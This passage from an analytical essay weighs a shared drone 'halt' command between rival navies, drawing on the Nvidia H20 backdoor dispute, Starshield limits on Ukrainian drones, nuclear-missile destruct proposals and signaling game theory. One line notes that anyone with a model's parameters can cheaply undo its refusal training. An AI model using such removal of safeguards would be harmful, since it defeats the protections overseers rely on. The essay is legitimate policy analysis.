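China acted faster on a suspicion about a supplier from a rival country. On 31 July 2025 its cyberspace regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market. The regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature (TRT World, 2025). Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator also told Nvidia to submit supporting material. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025).

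The fear had some basis, because American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips. But that was a proposal, and no one seems to have publicly demonstrated a remote shutdown in an H20. China acted on the possibility and expected Nvidia to show that the feature wasn't there, which is very hard to do. Navies with a shared halt would have a somewhat easier problem, because each would know that the halt existed and could build its own receiver instead of trusting foreign hardware.

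Besides issuing a denial, Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that any kill switch built into a chip is a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper chip of 1993 as a warning. With that chip, the US National Security Agency offered strong encryption but kept the government's access through stored keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and its existence undermined users' confidence.

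Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument. The company mainly objects to control without the owner's knowledge and consent, and it makes an exception for optional features that users control, such as wiping a lost phone. A shared halt would fall between the two, because the owner would consent to the arrangement in advance but could not refuse a particular halt.

### A remote limit that somebody did impose

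Ukraine's trouble with satellite links in late 2026 is better evidence, because the restriction was real. Many Ukrainian drones relied on Starshield, a military version of SpaceX's Starlink network. In mid-October the terminals stopped working on drones flying faster than about 160 kilometers an hour. *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (The Insider, 2026) quotes the Ukrainian communications specialist Serhii Beskrestnov as saying that the armed forces got no warning and that the limit disrupted a number of missions. Six weeks later drone operators were saying that their interceptors could no longer keep up with Russia's Shahed-type attack drones, according to *Starshield restrictions still hampering Ukraine's drone defenses, Zelensky tells BBC* (Goncharova, 2026).

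Ukraine could not even establish who had decided on the limit. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that the president ultimately decides its limits, according to Marinero (2026), in *The F-35's Software Dependencies*. Sources told Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, that the order came from there. President Volodymyr Zelensky told the BBC that asking the two sides was like "ping pong". On 2 December the answer was still in dispute, and SpaceX had by Kyiv's account cited a technical issue, as Vivdych (2026) wrote in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*

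In these reports, a partner of Ukraine's, not an enemy, apparently used legitimate access to change a setting at a terrible time for the user. The reports don't suggest that anybody forged a command or stole a key. A signed halt would at least identify the key used to sign it.

Yet Ukraine had asked for help of this kind earlier in the year. It contacted SpaceX after detecting a Russian drone using Starlink in late January, and the countermeasures included a speed limit of around 75 kilometers an hour, according to The Record. They also disrupted some Ukrainian units. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026) reports that Beskrestnov apologized to those units and called the step a temporary emergency measure. Ukraine thus accepted a remote restriction that disrupted its own forces, presumably because it expected Russia to lose more, but it had chosen the timing and Russia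 had no say in it.

### Making the command less useful to an enemy

The two navies could limit the halt to drones in the middle of the strait and leave out the weapons that guard their coasts, so those weapons would still fire on B's landing. This lowers D, but it also lowers L, because the weapons left out could keep an unwanted battle going. If a narrower halt cut L from 100 to 70 and D from 200 to 60, the expected benefit would fall to 1.75, but the tolerable q would rise from 1.25 to about 2.9 percent. With c at zero, narrowing the halt raises the tolerable q whenever it cuts D by a larger proportion than L.

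A halt could also expire quickly, which would make it more useful for stopping a fight than for winning one. Thirty minutes would probably be enough to interrupt an accidental battle and let leaders telephone each other, whereas landing an army takes hours. B could send another halt when the first ran out, so the agreement would need a quota, perhaps one per side per week. Even then, half an hour is a long time for an air raid, since a jet flying at 900 kilometers an hour covers 450 kilometers in that time.

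The enemy's authority to halt the weapons could also expire. A's drones might accept B's key for only a month at a time, after which A would have to renew it. If B started massing troops, A could let the key lapse. But A would be most tempted to do this during a crisis, when an accidental battle is also most likely.

The remaining reply is that many weapons already have remote links. A drone that can receive a recall or a new target from headquarters has a receiver, and the enemy is presumably already looking for flaws in it. Adding one more type of message might increase that danger only a little, especially if the message can only block firing. This is a good answer to worries about faulty receivers, but not to the worry about B's landing, because an ordinary recall link doesn't give the enemy a key. It also doesn't apply to weapons whose owners have deliberately left out such links, as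 the United States has done with its nuclear missiles, which can't be ordered to self-destruct in flight.

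## Why US nuclear missiles have no remote destruct command

American nuclear missiles offer the closest real test of the backdoor objection. For decades, scientists and former officials have proposed a radio command that would destroy a missile in flight after a mistaken launch. Only the missile's owner would hold the code. The United States has never fielded such a command, largely for fear that an enemy would learn to send it, an ability that a shared halt would deliberately give the enemy.

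Test missiles have long carried explosives that a safety officer on the ground can set off by radio if the missile strays. During an early test of the Trident II, a submarine-launched missile, the officer came within seconds of doing so, according to the physicist Sherman Frankel's *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). Deployed nuclear missiles have no such device. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) pointed out that a bomber can turn around, but nobody can call back or retarget a missile after launch.

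### What Strategic Air Command was afraid of

Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes General Thomas Power, an early SAC commander, as warning that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would create a "fail-disable potential", meaning that people with inside knowledge could turn the missiles into duds. The remark may originally have been about electronic locks on launching, but the fear is the same. The paper also cites Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, which describes SAC refusing to put the test missiles' destruct mechanism on operational ones because it worried that the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in midflight.

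The main risk of a remote destruct command is losing the entire missile force at once. If one receiver fails, Strategic Air Command loses one missile out of hundreds. But an enemy with the right codes could cancel the whole retaliation, and an enemy who only believed it had them might be tempted to strike first. A commander could therefore reasonably accept a fairly high chance of losing a few missiles but refuse even a tiny chance of losing them all.

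Frankel also found retired submarine commanders extremely uncomfortable with a destruct command, mainly because it would make their weapons more complex and less reliable. Forced to choose, though, they showed some preference for it over permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until somebody enters a code. Such a lock can stop a commander from firing at all, while a destruct command can only destroy the missile after launch.

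It's unclear how carefully anyone in government had weighed the idea by then. Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and its contractors for official studies of it, and asked program managers and former senior officials, including the defense secretaries Harold Brown and Robert McNamara, but found none. SAC may have refused more by reflex than by considered judgment, so its refusal is somewhat weaker evidence of what a government would decide after fully comparing the risks.

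### How the command would have worked

In Frankel's design, if a missile left its silo without an order from the president, sensors near the silo would report the launch to a control center. The satellites that already watched for the heat of Soviet missiles would also detect it. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for the satellites to detect, so each would carry a small transmitter to report its launch, after a delay to avoid revealing where the missile came from.

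Somebody would then have to decide whether the launch was unauthorized. Frankel reasoned that only the people authorized to order a launch can make that judgment, so the president, or whoever held the president's authority, would also decide whether to destroy the missile. If authority to launch passed to a lower command in a crisis, authority to destroy would have to pass with it.

The destruct code would usually travel by satellite, because the missile would soon be below the control center's horizon. Frankel calculated that a transmitter of only 12 watts, with a dish 40 centimeters across, could reach the warheads from a high orbit, even if it had to send 50 different codes six times each.

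The harder problem was convincing the target country that the missile was no longer a threat. The cheapest method would be to tell the warhead to disarm itself, but the target country's radar would still show an incoming missile, and its leaders might retaliate before it landed. Frankel therefore wanted the target country to be able to observe the destruction. Blowing up the missile while its engines were still burning would keep it off that country's radar, but the engines burn for only about five minutes, and detecting the launch and deciding what to do could easily take longer. The main plan was to destroy the warhead later, high above the Earth, after telling the target country over a hotline exactly where and when to look.

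Even an explosion might not convince the other side, because a dishonest owner could stage one that left the warhead intact. Frankel proposed setting off the warhead itself in space, at very low yield, so that the other side's satellites could detect the X-rays. A cruise missile could give a less violent signal by turning away, climbing high enough for radar to detect it and switching on a beacon.

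A halted drone in the strait raises the same problem, because an enemy that can't see that the drone has halted may still shoot first.

### Guessing the code and stealing it

Frankel's answer to SAC's fear began with arithmetic. The destruct code would be a random number stored in the missile and at the control center. With 32 binary digits there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible codes. A computer could broadcast all of them quickly, so the missile would accept only a limited number of tries. If it accepts n tries and there are N possible codes, an enemy who guesses at random succeeds with probability

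n / N

With 100 tries, the chance of guessing the code would be about 1 in 43 million. If each of 1,000 missiles had its own code and the enemy got 100 tries at each, the chance of destroying even one missile would be about 1 in 43,000. Each extra binary digit in the code would halve that chance.

A spy could steal the code instead of guessing it, so Frankel proposed changing the codes regularly and encrypting each new one with a random key before sending it between the missile and the control center. Different sites would hold the codes for different groups of missiles, so a spy at one missile field could threaten only a small part of the force. Several sites could also each hold part of a single code, as with the signing keys discussed earlier. If any three of five parts were enough to rebuild the code, for example, losing one site would not make it useless.

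Splitting the code slows the destruct command, since several sites have to act before the missile arrives. Frankel thought the delay was acceptable because an accidental launch would most likely happen when there was no all-out attack and communications still worked.

Frankel conceded that none of this could reduce the chance of espionage to zero. McGeorge Bundy, former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, told him in 1989 that "the President would want to be told that there is no risk." In the earlier adoption test, a president like this would insist that q be zero, however large the benefit.

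### The disable code

To meet this demand, Frankel added a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct receiver. The receiver would stay on in peacetime and during a crisis, when an unauthorized launch was the main worry. Once leaders had irrevocably decided on nuclear war, they could send the disable code, either before the launch order or after the launch. After that, a stolen destruct code would be useless, because nobody could turn the receiver back on remotely.

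Frankel saw no scientific, cryptographic or logical basis for rejecting the command on national security grounds if the disable code was included. That seems slightly too strong, because the disable code has to reach every missile before the enemy uses a stolen destruct code, and it has to work on receivers that may contain faults. Sending it while the missiles are in their silos would remove much of this danger, but only when leaders have time and are sure.

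Leaders who order a launch may well be unsure whether they are really under attack. In *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Karas (2001) judged that an accidental nuclear war would most likely begin after a false warning in an international crisis. Leaders would order the launch because they believed enemy missiles were on their way. Frankel would have kept the destruct receivers on in this case, giving leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether the attack was real. But if it was real, the enemy would have every reason to use a stolen destruct code in those minutes. The disable code therefore gives the least protection when the ability to take back a launch would be most valuable.

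Some also worried that leaders would launch more readily if they could change their minds. A president might "play chicken" by firing missiles and threatening to let them land. Frankel mentioned this but thought that forty years of nuclear history made it unrealistic. The problem seems easier to imagine with drones, because a navy that knew it could halt a fight might set its drones to return fire more aggressively, which would make the fight more likely.

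### A duty without a device

The United States and the Soviet Union had already promised to try to stop stray weapons. Under their 1971 Accidents Agreement, each country must notify the other at once if an accidental or unauthorized incident might lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war. The country whose weapon is involved must also make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage" (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, 1971).

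Frankel found this clause remarkable because the American government had never deployed a way to carry it out for a missile in flight. Many arms-control experts had forgotten the clause or paid it little attention. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had described the agreement as an international obligation to make every feasible effort to prevent accidental nuclear war.

The agreement does not require a destruct device, however, and another article leaves each country to improve its safeguards "as it deems necessary". A government that had no way to stop its missile could say that it had met its legal duty by making every effort open to it. This leeway probably made the agreement easier to sign, but it also suggests that a future promise to halt runaway drones would mean little unless it specified the equipment needed to do so.

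Frankel thought the United States and the Soviet Union could go further because each country's destruct command would protect the other's cities from an accidental launch. A country would also benefit from its own destruct command, since it would avoid retaliation for a launch it never ordered, but it would bear the cost and the risk of sabotage. Each therefore had a reason to install the device in exchange for the other doing the same. Frankel suggested that they share the cost of the relay satellites and put each country's secret circuits in a separate package.

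A hostile government might want its rival to install a destruct command because the government itself would be safer from accidents and might one day break the code. Washington could therefore have learned very little about Soviet intentions from Soviet support for an American device, and Strategic Air Command could even have taken that support as a warning.

### Nunn's proposal and its successors

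Interest in a destruct command continued after the Cold War. In *Moving Away from Doomsday* (2001), Nunn, a former US senator, imagined a briefing in which an officer admits to a new president that neither the United States nor Russia can divert or destroy its missiles after launch. Two months later, StrategyPage's *Strategic Weapons* (2001) reported that Nunn wanted the United States, Russia and other countries to install self-destruct devices, so that a government could destroy its own missile if a renegade colonel or a terrorist group fired it. Aviation Week's *Cheap Missile Defense* reported that Nunn presented this as the shortest and cheapest route to missile defense.

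RAND also studied the proposal in a report on accidental and unauthorized launches. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Nunn co-chaired, commissioned the report and announced it in *Nunn Urges Presidents Bush and Putin to Address Nuclear Dangers*. *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, by Mosher (2004), who helped write the report, lists the destruct command among the ten options that RAND examined in detail. RAND's plan called for the United States to begin consultations on the command early and to deploy a system that worked in the middle of a missile's flight within five to seven years, or by about 2010, but no such system followed.

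John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Peter Levin, a technology executive, revived the argument in 2024. They argue that two generations of officials have grossly underestimated how well engineers can protect a missile from tampering. They want a one-way radio link in Sentinel, the planned replacement for America's land-based Minuteman III missiles, so that a president could abort a strike after an accident or a reconciliation. Crews could program the codes just before launch, so an enemy who had studied the design still wouldn't know them.

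In their timetable, a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia, and a submarine's missile about half as long. Radio can reach the weapon for most of that time, but when the warhead reenters the atmosphere, hot gas around it blocks the signal, and at best a few seconds remain before detonation. A slow link would be enough, because at 50 bits a second, the rate Allen and Levin mention, a code of the length Frankel proposed would arrive in about two-thirds of a second.

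They are less convincing on the two problems that worried their predecessors. They assume that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics, though tampering was a large part of what SAC feared. They also list three options, which are blowing up the rocket, sending it into outer space, and disarming the warhead, but don't explain how Russia would know that an approaching warhead had been disarmed.

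As of December 2026, there is no public sign that the Pentagon has added the link to Sentinel. Nunn and the former energy secretary Ernest Moniz have more recently urged other nuclear-armed states to conduct a "fail-safe" review, as the United States has, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Such a review could recommend a destruct command, but nobody has publicly reported that the US review did.

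Russia appears to have made the same choice about its long-range missiles, though the public evidence is thinner. Flight International reported that when a Topol-M intercontinental missile blew up during its fifth test, Russia's rocket forces said they had been trying out the system that keeps test launches safe. The United States also uses destruct devices for this purpose.

The Soviet 8K14, a short-range missile known in the West as the Scud-B, did carry a self-destruct system in service. Missilery.info's *APR system for 8k14 missiles* describes how the system could destroy the warhead charge in the air if, for example, the missile swung more than ten degrees off its set course or its engine shut down at the wrong moment. Crews could choose which faults it watched for or switch it off entirely. The source describes no radio command, so an enemy would have had no code to steal. But because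 the system responded only to flight faults, it would not have stopped a missile that was launched on a mistaken order and flew correctly.

### What carries over to autonomous weapons

SAC's refusal counts heavily against a shared halt command for any weapon that a country relies on for its survival. Only the United States would have held the destruct command, which was meant to prevent an accidental nuclear strike, but SAC still rejected it for fear that an enemy might steal it. A government that reasoned this way about its nuclear missiles would be very unlikely to give an enemy a working code to stop them.

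The stakes are much lower for a few hundred drones. If an enemy wrongly halts them for an hour, the navy still has its crewed ships and aircraft, and the country still has whatever else deters an invasion. A president might then tolerate a risk that Bundy's president would not. But stopping a drone battle is also worth far less than saving a city, so the lower stakes don't necessarily make a halt command more worthwhile.

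Leaders have less time to stop a flash war in the strait than to stop a nuclear missile. A long-range missile takes up to half an hour to reach its target, whereas the shooting in the earlier example grew almost fortyfold in a little over three minutes. Mistakes are also harder to identify. A president knows whether he or she ordered a nuclear launch, but in a flash war each drone fires under rules that its navy approved in advance, so an officer can't identify the unwanted shots by checking for a missing order.

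The number of weapons affects how well a government can protect the codes. The United States has about 1,770 deployed nuclear warheads, by Allen and Levin's count, and Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic ones, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Each is expensive and guarded, and could have its own code. Drones are cheap, and the enemy will capture some of them. A code stored inside a drone, as Frankel's was inside the missile, would be captured with it, so a halt command for drones would need the digital signatures described earlier.

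They don't replace Frankel's other protection, spreading the codes so that a thief could get only a few. A shared halt has to stop a whole fleet quickly. A split signing key would be harder to steal, but a thief who had enough pieces could halt every drone with one forged message.

The disable code is the feature least suited to a halt command that both sides can invoke. It makes an owner-only command safer because the owner can disable it before going to war. But if both navies in the strait could disable a shared halt, Navy B, planning its landing, could secretly switch off the receivers in its own drones and then broadcast the halt. A's drones would stop while B's kept fighting, so A would lose the protection of halting both fleets together. Removing the disable code from the agreed design would not prevent this, because B could still change the software in its own drones, and A would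 have no easy way to check before the signal went out.

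## Why an enemy's promise to stand down may not be believed

Before navy A lets navy B's signal stop its drones, it needs some reason to believe that B's own drones will stop too. B can promise that they will, but B loses nothing by making the promise, and A can't look inside B's drones to check it. Economists call a message like this cheap talk. Cheap talk can still change what a listener does, and economists have worked out fairly precisely when a listener should take it into account.

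### When words carry information

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the example of a job applicant who knows her ability and an employer who doesn't. If an able worker would be bored in the easy job and a less able one would struggle in the hard job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the hard job pays more and nobody can easily monitor her work, she will claim to be able whether or not she is, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

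Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed cases where the speaker wants to mislead the listener only somewhat. They found that the speaker then reports a range instead of an exact figure, and that messages tend to be more informative when the two sides want similar things.

Suppose that B knows what share of its fleet would obey a halt, that A thinks every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, and that B always wants A's estimate to be ten points too high. B can't credibly give an exact figure, because A would subtract ten points and B, expecting this, would add ten more. However, B can credibly say whether the share is above or below 30 percent. A would then estimate 65 or 15 percent, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the true share is exactly 30 percent, B wants A to believe 40, which is equally far from both estimates. B prefers the lower estimate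 if the share is below 30 percent and the higher estimate if it is above, so B tells the truth. If B wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even this rough answer would not be credible.

A navy planning an attack would want A to believe that every drone will halt, whether or not that is true. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) points out that no message can be informative when the speaker always wants the same response.

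### Two navies promise to halt

A promise about future actions can change what the speaker wants to do. The table gives invented ratings of how good each navy would consider the outcome of a fight in the strait. A's rating comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B halts | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 4 / 4 | 0 / 3 |
| **A fights** | 3 / 0 | 2 / 2 |

If A thinks B will halt with probability p, halting is worth 4p to A on average. Fighting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). So A should halt only if

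4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2/3

At 60 percent, for example, halting is worth 2.4 and fighting 2.6. A fights, although both navies would rather have halted together.

Suppose B radios "we are halting." Farrell and Rabin would call this message self-committing, because B would want to carry it out if A believed it. B would get 4 by halting alongside A and only 3 by fighting on. But they would not call the message self-signaling, which requires that B want A to believe it only if it is true. If B had decided to fight, it would still want A to believe the message, because it would get 3 if A halted and only 2 if A fought. It would therefore send the same message, much as a soldier might feign surrender.

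The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that A learns nothing from B's promise to halt, because B would make it whether or not it meant to halt. This is so even though B would want to keep the promise if A believed it. Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested this disagreement by having 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students, play games of this kind for small sums. In one version, cooperating was worthwhile only if the other player was at least two-thirds likely to cooperate, as in the halt game. Across all versions, both players cooperated 16 percent of the time when they couldn't communicate, and 86 percent of the time when one of them could first send a written note saying what they intended to do. An earlier experiment by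 Clark, Kay and Sefton, which Charness describes, found a weaker effect. Players promised to cooperate 81 percent of the time but cooperated only 42 percent of the time.

This looks encouraging for the halt, but when everyone knew that the sender had chosen an action before writing the note, both players cooperated only 38 percent of the time, and some groups stopped cooperating almost entirely. A navy that has spent a year planning a landing is more like that sender. A promise from a navy surprised by an accidental battle deserves somewhat more trust, because that navy is more like a sender who hasn't yet chosen. A may not know which kind of navy it is facing.

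If we raise the 3 in the table to 5, the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. B gets 5 instead of 4 by fighting when A halts, and 2 instead of 0 by fighting when A fights, so both navies fight and end up with 2. Trust no longer helps, because A would fight even if it were certain that B would halt. Charness also ran a game with this structure. Senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time, and both players cooperated 2 percent of the time.

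Lowering the payoff for fighting on alone would help. If it were only 2, a navy would have nothing to gain by deceiving the enemy, and halting would make sense at any p of one-half or more. Leaving coastal defenses out of the halt, as suggested earlier, would lower this payoff, since the halted side could still do some damage to a navy that cheated.

### Paying to be believed

B counts as sincere if its number is 3 and insincere if it is 5, but A doesn't know which it is. Both kinds of navy would make the same promise, so A might ask B to back its promise by giving something up.

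In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs by spending something up front that can't be recovered, as when a government pays to mobilize troops, or tie hands by arranging to suffer later for breaking a commitment, for instance by making a public pledge that voters will remember. According to Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the second idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that states could make threats more believable by limiting their own choices.

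A costly signal separates sincere from insincere senders when both of these conditions hold:

- A sincere sender gains at least as much from being believed as the signal costs it.
- An insincere sender gains less from being believed than the signal costs it.

In the halt game, if the other side believes a navy's promise to stand down, it halts instead of fighting. This raises a sincere navy's payoff from 2 to 4, a gain of 2, and an insincere navy's from 2 to 5, a gain of 3. If sending a signal lowers either navy's payoff by the same amount, whether or not the signal is believed, an insincere navy will send any signal that a sincere one would, and A learns nothing from it. To separate them, a signal must lower an insincere navy's payoff by more than 3 and a sincere navy's by no more than 2.

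*Demonstrating Restraint* reaches the same conclusion about a case with much higher stakes. It examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government would gain more than a restrained one from averting a preventive attack, so it would be willing to match any sunk cost a restrained one might incur, and then wait.

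Tied hands work better, at least in theory. If fighting on after a promise to halt brought a penalty of more than 1, an insincere navy would get less than 4 by cheating, so it would do better to keep its word as long as it expected A to halt. But someone has to impose the penalty, and *Demonstrating Restraint* doubts that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy when the country benefited. A government that had just won an island would probably be popular at home. Foreign governments might be more likely to punish it. The paper raises the concern that a country with overwhelming AI would no longer care what they thought, but a country that has only won a strait still needs trading partners and allies.

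A sincere promise to stand down may also not last, because the government that made it can lose an election or become greedier as an easy victory comes within reach. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the type shift problem. It affects a halt command meant to last for years more than it affects a promise made during one battle.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two kinds of cost. Installment costs are incurred in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are incurred up front, but the sender can recover some of them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, only reducible costs made a signal more believable even when the costs were low. Quek was mostly interested in threats, so the result may not carry over to reassurance.

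*Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that a state place assets with an outside party and forfeit them if it breaks its commitment. Two navies could do this with money. The deposit would have to be worth more than the advantage of cheating, and the navies would need to agree on when they got it back, since one could wait for the refund and then cheat. Someone would also have to decide whether any strikes that landed after the halt broke the commitment.

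### Taking a smaller risk first

B could also behave well in a minor clash before A trusted it in a major one. Kydd (2000) argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes and tests a version of this argument in which two states meet twice. Each state knows whether it is benign or hostile but can only estimate the chance that the other is benign.

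If the stakes of the first meeting are very low, a hostile state cooperates, because it gives up little and can exploit the other's trust later. If they are very high, even a benign state doesn't dare to cooperate. At stakes in between, only benign states take the risk, so cooperation is convincing evidence of benign intent. Kydd concluded that this middle range always exists, however little the two sides trust each other at first.

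That conclusion fails when trust is low, given the numbers in the halt game. Suppose each navy thinks the other is 40 percent likely to be sincere, and let s be the stakes of the first clash divided by the stakes of the second. In the first clash, sincere navies are supposed to halt and insincere ones to fight. In the second, each navy trusts its opponent only if that opponent halted in the first. The table shows the total payoff each kind of navy can expect from the two clashes.

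| | Halts in the first clash | Fights in the first clash |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere navy** | 2.8 + 1.6s | 2 + 2.4s |
| **Insincere navy** | 3.2 + 1.6s | 2 + 3.2s |

The sincere navy is willing to halt in the first clash if the stakes are no higher than in the major one. The insincere navy will fight in the first clash, and so reveal itself, only if the stakes are at least three-quarters of those in the major one. A much smaller clash therefore can't test sincerity. If each navy thought the other less than about 29 percent likely to be sincere, no first clash of any size would distinguish a sincere navy from an insincere one.

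The difference comes from the payoffs. In the version Yoder and Haynes tested, hostile and benign states gain the same amount from being trusted in the second meeting. Here, the insincere navy gains 3 and the sincere one gains 2. Kydd's condition about willingness to take risks therefore matters a great deal, and a navy that could win an island by cheating may not meet it.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, play the game for money, with payoffs that favored the theory. The participants still trusted each other less than the theory predicts. Cooperation did work best at intermediate stakes, but even at those stakes, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign.

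The experiment's results on partial evidence are more encouraging. Benign players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. The higher figure is still not close to certainty, but it exceeds the two-thirds that the halt game requires. *Demonstrating Restraint* similarly argues that a rival who is merely unsure about American intentions may need only modest reassurance.

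### Publishing, demonstrating and going first

B's easiest step would be to publish a halt standard that specifies the radio frequencies, message format and method of checking signatures. This would require very little of B, so an insincere navy would do it as readily as a sincere one. The standard would still be useful, because two navies that both want to halt need a signal that both navies' drones can read. A public promise to obey it might add a small penalty for breaking it, if anyone outside the strait cared about the breach.

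A demonstration before foreign observers would cost more and reveal more. The observers could watch a drone begin an attack run, receive the signal and turn away, which would at least show that B can build a working halt. But the demonstration would test only the drones on display, and if B chose them, A would learn nothing about B's other drones.

A would do better to choose the drones at random. If a fifth of B's large fleet ignored the signal, ten drones picked at random would all obey only about 11 percent of the time, so A would probably discover the problem. Thirty would all obey only about 0.1 percent of the time. Random selection therefore protects well against B leaving some drones out, but it doesn't stop B from changing the whole fleet's software after the observers have gone home.

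The strongest of these signals would be for B to load A's key into its own drones first, letting A halt them before A did the same in return. A sincere B would take a risk, since A could exploit the opening. An insincere B might risk more, because A could stop its drones in the middle of a planned attack. A separating signal, one that a sincere B would send and an insincere B would not, needs this difference in risk.

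Whether exposing its drones to a halt command makes B's promise believable depends on what B is planning. The landing described earlier doesn't need drones, so B would give up little by exposing them. Exposing only a small part of the fleet would also prove little, for the same reason that good behavior in a minor clash does. And A would have to know that the exposure was real. It could find out by sending a halt without warning, perhaps under an agreement that allowed a few surprise tests a year. But if B expected these tests, it could keep the receivers on in peacetime and turn them off the night before the landing.

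### Whether hardware turns talk into commitment

An engineer might reply that B wouldn't have to promise anything if every drone had a built-in halt receiver that physically prevented it from firing after a valid signal, because B's intentions would no longer matter. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this a foreclosure guarantee, because it would remove an option instead of making it less attractive.

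A halt command built into hardware would take longer to remove. New software might reach several hundred drones overnight, but replacing a sealed circuit in each of them could take weeks, and many technicians would have to know about it. If A could see that work begin, it would have time to withdraw B's key from its own drones. Hardware could therefore work as a commitment during a short crisis, even if B could eventually undo it.

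But B owns the drones, and the people who install a circuit can usually find a way around it. They might not even need to touch it, since a technician could block the halt signal by wrapping the receiver's antenna in metal foil. The designers could prevent this by making each drone need a regular "permission to fire" message, but then anyone with a jammer could stop the drones.

Existing locks on weapons don't solve this problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites the code locks on nuclear weapons as evidence that states can credibly restrict how their own weapons work, but acknowledges that these locks restrain individuals, not the military as a whole. The government that holds the codes can open the locks whenever it likes. The paper also discusses tamper-resistant hardware that could enforce limits on AI systems, but this hardware might take several more years to develop.

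Software is even harder to verify. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) considered a treaty that would allow remotely controlled weapons but ban those that choose their own targets. They warned that converting one to the other could be as simple as flipping a software switch, and judged it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon had no such option. No military would allow the inspection this required.

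B could more easily prove that a halt function exists, because a test can show it working. It would be harder to prove that the drone contains no second instruction to ignore the halt on a certain date or in a certain place, which is the same kind of negative claim. If an AI model controls the drone, B would also have to show that nobody had altered the model since the inspection. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests.

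The general trend may not help A. Horowitz and Scharre warned in their 2021 report for CNAS that as military power moves into software, governments may find it harder to judge what a rival's forces can do. They allowed that the opposite could happen if AI makes intelligence gathering much better. The first possibility seems more likely for a halt command, since even excellent satellite images don't show a weapon's code.

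### What the enemy can watch

A can at least use radar to see whether a drone turned back after a signal, and crews on A's ships would notice if it kept shooting. Gubrud and Altmann thought that a state would find it hard to hide a program for fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons need extensive testing. This reassures A less when B's drones can already fight. B would need to test only that they could ignore the signal, and it could do this indoors with a handful of them.

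Records made during a battle might help more. Gubrud and Altmann wanted to prove afterward that a person had ordered each attack, and proposed fitting weapons and control stations with a "glass box", a recorder whose design would be open to everyone. For a halt, it could work like this:

1. The drone records when it receives a halt signal and when it fires.
2. The glass box computes a short code, called a hash, from that record and stores it with the time.
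3. Inspectors collect the hashes at regular visits, while the owner keeps the full records.
4. In a dispute, the owner hands over the record, and the inspectors check that it still produces the same hash.

The owner couldn't rewrite the record later, because changing even one digit would change the hash. The hash reveals nothing about tactics, which might make navies more willing to accept the box.

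The glass box can't stop a drone that ignores a halt, and the record may sink with the drone. The box also wouldn't detect the foil, since a drone that never received the signal would accurately record receiving nothing. A would need separate evidence, such as a nearby ship's recording of the broadcast, to show that the drone should have received it. But a trustworthy record would help outsiders decide whether to punish B or hand over its deposit, which makes tying hands more practical.

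Inspecting halt receivers covers only the weapons A knows about. B could keep fifty unregistered drones without receivers in a warehouse and let inspectors examine the rest. Finding the hidden drones would take much more intrusive inspections, and a navy that refused them might be planning to cheat or just protecting ordinary secrets.

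## How stronger and weaker sides value a halt differently

Navy A might not want a halt even if it could be sure that navy B's drones would obey. A halt leaves each side with the ships, drones and positions it has when the signal arrives, which helps the side that would have lost by fighting on at the expense of the side that would have won.

Suppose the stronger side expects to gain 10 by fighting on and the weaker side expects to lose 10. Each also faces a chance r that the battle grows into a disaster, such as a general war, that would cost it 100. If halting is worth zero to both sides, fighting on is worth

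- 10 − 100r to the stronger side
- −10 − 100r to the weaker side

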